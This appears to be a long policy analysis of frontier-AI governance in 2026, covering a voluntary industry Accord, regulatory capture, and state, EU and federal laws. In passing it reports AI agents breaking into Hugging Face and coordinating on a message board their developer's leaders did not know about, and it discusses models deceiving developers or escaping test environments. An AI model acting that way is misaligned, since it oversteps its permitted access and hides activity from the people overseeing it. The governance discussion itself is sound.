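Signatories can also rely on consent to limit one another, as far as competition law allows. Elon Musk described the Accord as executives "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). If five of the six companies later chose a grading standard that the sixth opposed, the sixth's signature from September would not show that it had accepted that standard, so the group would need a fair way to decide.

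A legislature's laws bind even the companies that lobbied against them, so its authority cannot depend on each company's consent. That authority comes mostly from procedure, because voters choose the legislators, courts can review their laws, and a later legislature can repeal them. This justification is weaker for foreigners, who have no vote. Alberto quotes China's Global Times as complaining that Amodei's plan would "exclude China from the global Al governance system". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* raises a similar problem for India, which it places third in AI, because every measure meant to slow China would slow India too.

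### Limits on companies that did not sign

The Accord gives its signatories no power over outsiders, but they control things outsiders need. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and Google rents out computing power. Signatories could use that position in several ways.

Developers could set a standard that customers come to expect. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body that would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Hospitals and banks could then insist that developers use a certified auditor.

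Chip makers and cloud companies could apply more direct pressure. Suppose every large cloud company's contracts forbade customers to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without a safety certificate. A start-up would sign because it could not get enough chips any other way, and the cloud companies could then say it had consented. David Hume answered this kind of argument in 1748. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If only one cloud company had this rule, the start-up could go elsewhere, and its signature would be much better evidence of consent.

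Developers can also restrict access to their models. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because the models' safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. The American Conservative reports that it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A company may normally decide what its own product will do, and Hugging Face had an alternative. A joint rule that also removed access to GLM would have left Hugging Face unable to investigate the attack.

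Consent alone cannot justify limits on developers outside the agreement. Good results might justify some action in an emergency. If Anthropic learned that a start-up's model was breaking into hospitals, it could warn the hospitals, tell the authorities and cut off the start-up's access to Claude. The danger would justify these steps, which should end when the danger does. A permanent certificate requirement would also restrict developers whose models had harmed nobody, because of a forecast by their competitors.

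### The case for industry authority

AI companies know more about the technology than anyone else. In July Demis Hassabis called for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of its money so that it could hire excellent technical staff and afford large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The government was short of such staff. In June a former White House staffer wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that they knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI.

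This is a strong reason to listen to the companies' engineers, and probably to let them help write the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should accept in return for better software. That decision depends on what people value, and engineers have no special knowledge of that.

Companies can also act quickly. Amodei argued that laws take time while AI advances fast, so companies should set standards together while legislators work (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea for the Accord at a state dinner, and the companies signed it the following week, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). They could move this fast partly because they did not have to consult smaller developers or the public.

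The most practical argument is that governments have not acted. In early September, both kinds of regulator under consideration in Washington were industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight for their standards body but planned to proceed without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

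But parts of the industry seem to have helped cause the government's inaction. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump not to sign the draft order in May. Musk and Meta denied this, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. According to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each called the White House later in the summer, and a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared. If those accounts are right, the callers' companies can hardly cite the lack of public rules to justify setting private rules for other developers.

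Anthropic has a better claim because it has asked for legislation, but a government's decision not to restrict start-ups does not give Anthropic the right to restrict them. The lack of restrictions may also be temporary, since Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

### What the critics say, and how the companies reply

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails, but in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he objects to letting a few dominant companies write them while also deciding how fast the technology moves. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

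Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose ratings counted under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites a European competition-law exemption of 1985. Carmakers had sought it so that they could control who sold and serviced their cars, arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical.

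The ratings comparison fits some AI evaluators better than others. It fits Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has hired as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but the magazine points out that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This financial link is indirect, but a start-up that failed a METR evaluation would be right to ask about it.

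OpenAI replies that good standards would help smaller companies. Altman wrote that standards should prevent the concentration of power and ensure that new and open-model companies can compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*. He and Pachocki added that standards let more people outside the laboratories help shape the technology. That is the right aim, but a start-up would want to know how many votes it would have in setting the standards.

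Gomez has commercial interests of his own, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He praised Trump for opposing self-regulation two weeks before Trump announced that the companies were "going to police themselves".

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Dave Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, Karpf expects evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Pay is part of the problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that while working beside its staff will eventually apply for one. Matching those salaries would require money from funders who, Karpf says, are themselves heavily invested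 in Anthropic.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he would rather hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce the rules strictly. Amodei agrees with more of this than Karpf acknowledges. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to thezvi. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with every safety law, though he doesn't think liability alone is enough. Their remaining disagreement is largely about who should design the rules. Karpf notes that the rules Amodei favours tend to match what Anthropic already does.

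Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, accept private safety talks only as a stopgap, structured to last "until real leadership arrives in Washington". OpenAI agrees with them that such talks need no antitrust exemption. Amodei also proposes pursuing voluntary standards alongside legislation. But once customers and insurers rely on a private standard, its owners will be reluctant to give it up. An expiry date would make their promise to do so more believable.

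The companies could profit from a slowdown even if it excluded nobody. Frontier training is extremely expensive, and The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leaders cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. Amodei responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi thinks this is true only in some cases.

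### Voluntary commitments under six tests

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares voluntary commitments with five other ways of governing powerful technology. Rost asks the same six questions of each arrangement, drawn from political theory, and gives one of four ratings. "Strong" means that working institutions meet the requirement, and "adequate" allows for minor gaps. "Strained" means that the arrangement meets the requirement only partly and needs reform to do better. "Failing" means that it does not meet the core requirement and has no mechanism that could.

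| Dimension | Question | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | US regulation of AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those under the rules get public reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must developers explain themselves to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can an outsider correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
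| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the right level of government? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost rates accountability on three things: information about what a company does, a forum where it must justify itself, and somebody who can impose consequences. American medical-device regulation provides all three through a public database of injuries and malfunctions, advisory committees, and the power to order recalls. Rost found none of them in the voluntary commitments, which were the 2023 White House pledges, the Seoul pledges and the companies' own safety policies.

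These ratings are Rost's own judgement, made with a framework Rost also designed. Six cases are too few to show what causes a bad rating. Voluntary commitments apply to the most capable AI systems and also have the weakest institutions, and either could explain their rating. Rost acknowledges all this and calls the patterns hypotheses. The ratings date from April 2026, before the Accord was made and METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic now gives outsiders far more information, so a new assessment might raise its accountability rating from failing to strained. The rating would probably go no higher, because METR still cannot impose consequences.

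Of the paper's examples, the nuclear one is the closest to a limit on outsiders. Rost rates the legitimacy of international nuclear inspections as adequate, partly because states accept them voluntarily in return for civilian technology. But non-domination is strained, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep nuclear weapons while prohibiting others from acquiring them. Companies that kept training frontier models while denying others the chips to start would be open to the same objection, and would have less consent from those they restricted.

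### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

In September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why companies often ask to be regulated. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the classic account of regulatory capture, he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit.

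In Stigler's explanation, a government can help a company by keeping out newcomers, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. The gains go to a few companies, while the costs are spread over everyone else. Suppose a licensing rule lets three AI companies charge 50 million subscribers an extra $1 a month. Each subscriber loses $12 a year, which is hardly worth fighting over, but each company gains $200 million a year and can hire many lobbyists. Legislators therefore hear mostly from the companies, whose experts may also be the only people able to draft the technical details.

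An AI licence could keep out newcomers, and a ban on publishing weights could remove a cheap substitute for closed models. The American Conservative draws a parallel with American railways, which lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates. This helped their cartel catch members who secretly offered discounts. Published safety records would likewise show which developer was breaking a joint limit. The magazine takes this as evidence of a cartel, but any honest agreement to slow down would need the same information.

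Stigler's theory is about laws, so it does not favour legislation over private pacts. A private cartel struggles to stop members cheating and newcomers entering, but a law can fine the cheats and refuse licences to the newcomers. If Anthropic or OpenAI drafted a licensing statute and Congress passed it unchanged, the statute would have been adopted through a better procedure than the Accord, but a start-up might be worse off. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's November essay explains at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects incumbents with large legal departments to write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

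Officials can treat companies arbitrarily without being captured by anybody. In June the government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies. A post on Hyperdimensional argued that this amounted to licensing in which nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's view.

The capture theory fits some events of 2026 badly. The New Indian Express points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. The industry was also divided. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI reportedly opposed the proposed oversight body because it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Stigler's theory can still explain this split if each company wants the rules that benefit it, or no rules at all. For example, before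 the May order collapsed, technology companies reportedly lobbied to cut the government's access to new models from 90 days to 14.

A company's profit from a rule also does not show that the rule is bad. When American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales, preachers and illegal sellers both benefited, but the sellers' profits did not prove the preachers wrong about alcohol. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists".

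### Telling protection from honest caution

Motives are hard to observe, but the terms of a proposal and the conduct of its author provide some evidence.

A developer that proposes a limit for others is more believable if it follows that limit first. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period it wants made law. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the company's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. However, Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

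The form of the limit also affects whether a follower can catch up. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's score 50. If a rule caps everyone's progress at 10% a year, they will reach about 161 and 81 after five years, and the leader's score will still be double the follower's. If the rule instead requires extra safeguards at a score of 120, it restrains the leader first and lets the follower catch up. The New Indian Express says that such checkpoints freeze the companies' rank order. That seems more true of a cap on the rate of progress, though checkpoints could also freeze the order if the follower can't afford the certificate.

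The cost of a safety audit can weigh far more heavily on small developers than on large ones. A yearly audit that costs $3 million takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion, but 30% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. If the leading companies refuse to exempt small developers or scale the audit to the danger, they are probably protecting themselves from competition. But companies can also exempt small firms and still be protecting themselves. During the Great Depression, the president of General Electric proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees.

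The protections a company turns down are also evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wanted safety from competitors and lawsuits would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from liability. Amodei opposes such a liability shield and wants federal law to set a minimum that most state rules may exceed. This is some of the better evidence that Anthropic's caution is sincere. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has chosen the right limits, because sincere people also find it easy to believe that their own practices should be the standard.

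### Minimum conditions for limiting non-members

Anthropic has acknowledged that a pause by one company would not create the "wider deliberative process" that AI currently lacks, as Lawfare quotes it. A group of companies that wants to limit outsiders has to build at least part of that process, because it cannot rely on their consent. Five conditions seem to be the minimum:

1. The group publishes its criteria before it applies them, including which models the rule covers, what counts as a pass and how to apply. The government's unpublished August framework would not meet this condition.
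2. The same rule applies to members and outsiders at the same level of danger. It covers the members' unreleased models too, since a leader could otherwise restrict a start-up's product while using a more dangerous model internally.
3. The group gives written reasons for each refusal, with enough evidence for the developer to fix the problem or dispute the finding. If part of the evidence would help an attacker, an independent expert can examine it for the developer.
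4. The developer can appeal to people whom the members neither employ nor can dismiss. The appeal needs a deadline of weeks, because a start-up may run out of cash while it waits. In an emergency the group could act first, but the limit should lapse unless the appeal body confirms it.
5. Outsiders help to make the rules. Smaller developers, publishers of open-weight models, independent safety researchers and members of the public need enough votes to block a rule, and the group should pay for their time. If the six signatories of the Accord held six of nine seats on a committee, the other three members could object to every rule and still lose every vote.

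## What do mandatory rules add, and where do they fall short?

Unlike a private group, a legislature has the authority to bind developers that never agreed to its rules. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws for developers of frontier models. These laws include fines for violations, but a company that obeys all of these laws can still choose its own release dates.

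### Four laws compared

California's S.B. 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but considered parts of it too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's S.B. 315, signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its outside audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

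The EU's AI Act is older and broader. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

The Illinois reporting deadline and audit terms in the table come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text.

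| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | General-purpose models, with stricter duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of any size |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
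| Testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Developer must test; outside testers optional |
| Special right of access | None | None | The auditor, to documents | The Commission, to documents and the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
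| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have faced the EU's stricter duties but no duties under the state laws. The Commission can also designate smaller models for the stricter duties. CSIS notes that the EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state laws concentrate on disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

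The states' revenue test leaves a gap because a new company could raise enough from investors to train a very large model before it had sold anything. At the price of Grok 4's training, 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million. Under S.B. 53, that company would have to publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so its duties would be not much stronger than a voluntary commitment. California's legislators chose to spare smaller companies and acknowledged that they might need another law if those companies' models became dangerous.

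### What the state laws can enforce

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, judges its safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds. For example, if a company commits in its framework to a week of biological tests before each launch and then launches after only two days of testing, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The attorney general could not bring that claim against a company that had left the tests out of its framework.

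The company can also change the promise, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. S.B. 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for S.B. 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. The law discourages companies from breaking promises, but it may encourage them to make weaker ones.

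The state laws cover some risks from models that a company never releases. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the oversight office must agree to the change. Such an assessment could have covered the prototype behind the July break-in.

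The duty to report incidents might not have helped in that case. S.B. 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

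The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth heading could have required OpenAI to report it, and the company's lawyers could have argued that it didn't apply because the agents exploited software flaws without deceiving the company. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable by itself, although a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for months before anyone got hurt.

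S.B. 53 gives employees more protection than any voluntary agreement. A developer may not punish staff responsible for handling critical safety risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one without the company's approval must rely on other protections.

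The fines are small for the largest companies. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. A single $1 million fine would not deter it from an early launch that was worth $100 million, even if it were certain to get caught. Several violations could cost more, and the bad publicity might matter more than the money. Under the EU's limit of 3% of yearly revenue, the same company could owe $900 million.

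### Registration, audits and recalls

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the oversight office's costs. Although this resembles a licence, the statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact details, with no evidence that the model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of what it owes. The office can add reporting requirements later, which could make the register more useful, but the act does not set a test that a model must pass.

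Illinois requires outside audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Under the engrossed bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking, but must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

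These terms improve on the Accord, which lets each company decide what its auditor sees and publishes. But the company still picks and pays the auditor, who mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, even if that framework sets low standards. An unfavorable report would not stop a launch, although it would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The Commission can order a developer to hand over documents, appoint independent experts to examine a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company that refuses can be fined. However, a developer can put a model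 on the market before the Commission has examined it, and the Act generally exempts research and development done before the model goes on the market.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is the bill that comes closest to a federal release gate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes, and hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

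The review would last 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the government could extend it once, by another 30 days. A model submitted on January 4 could wait until March 5. If the NSA recommended a stronger filter during the review, the developer would generally have to install it before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

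The bill would require much of what the June 2026 executive order only invites companies to do. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. This argument is convincing for weapons, but less so for other dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators, where organisations like METR have more experience. Like the order, the bill does not clearly cover prototypes that companies use only internally.

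Lawmakers have also considered blunter powers. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that by June 2026, newer state bills no longer included this "kill switch". According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it returned in July, after the break-in, in a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

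### Three other federal plans

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, resembles the state laws but has larger fines. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish safety frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes audits by independent verification organisations that the Commerce Department would oversee, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

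In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models, and their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that this would turn the existing minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". A single standard would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but the three state laws already use nearly the same definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That benefit seems too small to justify preventing states from responding to new dangers for three years, especially when the draft contains no reported power to block a release.

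Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including ways to prevent agents from escaping their test environments. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who suggested a sensible division of work, with national security officials testing for weapons and private evaluators testing for deception and escapes. The framework has no legislative text, and its penalties are undecided. It calls for "heightened review" of the most dangerous models, which could mean anything from an extra report to a ban on release.

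Republican senators were working separately. Majority Leader John Thune said in the autumn that he was preparing a bill, in talks that did not include Cantwell. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal response to differing state laws. The Democrats' November victory strengthens Cantwell's position, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

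### From aviation rules to limits on internal use

Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 because he thought it was too early to know exactly which dangers to regulate. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

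The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework that month and said it was more confident about some parts than others.

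The aviation comparison is imperfect. The FAA can test an aircraft against failures that engineers understand well, such as a cracked wing or a stalled engine, but evaluators have no equally settled test for whether a model will try to escape human control. An AI agency would more often have to decide on incomplete evidence, so its decisions would face more legal challenges and political pressure.

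Amodei's November essay extends the June proposal, which covered releases, to what happens inside the company. Mynavi News lists five principles for legislation, each of which Anthropic has begun to follow in some form.

| Principle | What Anthropic does voluntarily | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publishes a risk report every three to six months | Assessments when training starts, when internal use starts and at release, plus disclosure of serious incidents |
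| Testing and audits | Invites outside testers but makes the final decision | Tests by the government or approved bodies, with official power to stop release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Has given METR staff broad access, with exceptions | Access close to an employee's |
| Waiting period | Is trying a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator can extend |
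| Safety standards that rise with ability | Delayed its next training run and restricted access to the computers that run its most sensitive models | Official power to halt training or deployment if safeguards fall short |

The second and fifth rows matter most because they would take the final decision away from the company. In the first row, the law would add assessments while they can still influence a decision. thezvi welcomes mandatory risk reports but doubts that a legislator could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. Leading companies already test their models, so a law that only required tests would change little unless somebody could act on the results.

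The June version of Amodei's proposals, which focused on deployment, would have done little about the July break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved. Under the November version, OpenAI would have had to assess the prototype before using it internally, and officials could have stopped that use. They might not have done so, however, since OpenAI's own leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

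Some lawmakers think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Amodei's plan would let development continue if the safeguards are adequate, while Casar would prohibit some systems outright. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make such systems safe in time.

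### Capping the size of training runs

None of the four laws sets a maximum size for a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Frontier training would therefore end, although people could keep using existing models.

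The countries would enforce the cap by locating chips, requiring owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and checking what the chips were doing. Sixteen chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% efficiency, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small cluster poses little threat to the cap. But a developer that secretly connected a hundred such clusters could reach it in about 18 days if the connections were fast enough. Inspectors would therefore also need to know where chips went after leaving the factory.

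Better algorithms would undermine this limit, as they would any compute threshold. The proposal therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the compute limit, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a small computer and a few colleagues. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that further AI progress could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

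A treaty of this kind deals directly with foreign rivals, which no domestic law can do. But if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, it would do far more harm than Amodei's plan, because it stops safe frontier models as well as dangerous ones. Its supporters reply that nobody can yet reliably tell which are which.

### Can governments enforce these rules?

Public testers need skilled people and a lot of equipment. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth twice that each year. If CAISI paid the $400,000 that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, hiring 250 people would use up the $100 million and leave nothing for chips.

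Testing a model costs much less than building one, so a regulator doesn't need a developer's budget. A law can require developers to provide the compute for tests, and New York already makes large developers pay for its oversight office. This funding is safer than a voluntary donation because a company cannot withdraw it after a bad result. Hiring enough experts is harder, but agencies could authorise private evaluators to do part of the work and employ a smaller number of experts to check it.

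Too few staff can also mean missed deadlines. Suppose the NSA has enough people to review three models at a time under the American AI Security Act, and developers submit five. It could review three properly and let the other two be released unreviewed, or rush all five reviews. Companies might submit several substantial changes at once to overload the reviewers.

The deadline exists because an agency that could delay forever could block a model without ever explaining why. A better rule would let a model go ahead at the deadline if early tests had found no dangerous ability. If they had found one, the agency would have to ask a court for more time and show the judge its evidence. This would protect developers if officials fail to act, without letting the most worrying models through because the agency is short of staff.

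A slower problem is that thresholds go out of date. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall outside all three state laws. S.B. 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid its threshold by shifting compute to those stages. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU can act faster because it can designate a smaller model as covered, but this leaves companies less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

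Developers could also move their offices to a state such as Texas, but they would still have customers in the states they left, and New York's law covers models deployed there as well as those developed there. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few companies would give up that much business to avoid a safety framework and an audit. Moving is a more serious threat to rules on training and internal use, because a company can do both far from its customers. Those rules probably need federal law, and eventually agreements with other countries.

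A foreign developer that sells subscriptions in California has revenue to lose there, but one that publishes its weights from abroad may have no office, revenue or staff that an American court could reach. A state could fine such a developer and never collect the money. Governments can still keep its models out of public agencies and restrict its supply of chips. These measures would slow some developers, but anyone could download a model that was already public. This limits domestic law, but it limits a voluntary pledge that the foreign developer never signed at least as much.

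The last problem is political, because the companies that would otherwise have written a weak pledge can also weaken a compulsory rule. New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the amendments cut both fines by 90% and replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. Legislators had already dropped compulsory outside audits from the act and from S.B. 53.

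The opposite danger is that a government uses its powers against companies it dislikes. The June order against Anthropic gave no detailed reasons, and it had a far greater commercial effect than any fine under S.B. 53 would. Such abuse would be harder if the law allowed intervention only on narrow grounds, required written reasons and gave companies quick access to a court. Having several enforcers reduces both dangers. A state attorney general could still sue if a federal agency ignored a violation, and a judge could throw out a weak case brought by one official.

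### Lawsuits under general law

S.B. 53 adds to a developer's existing legal duties and leaves existing legal remedies in place. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This complaint is more direct than S.B. 53 easily allows, because that law mostly concerns whether a company published a framework, followed it and told the truth about it.

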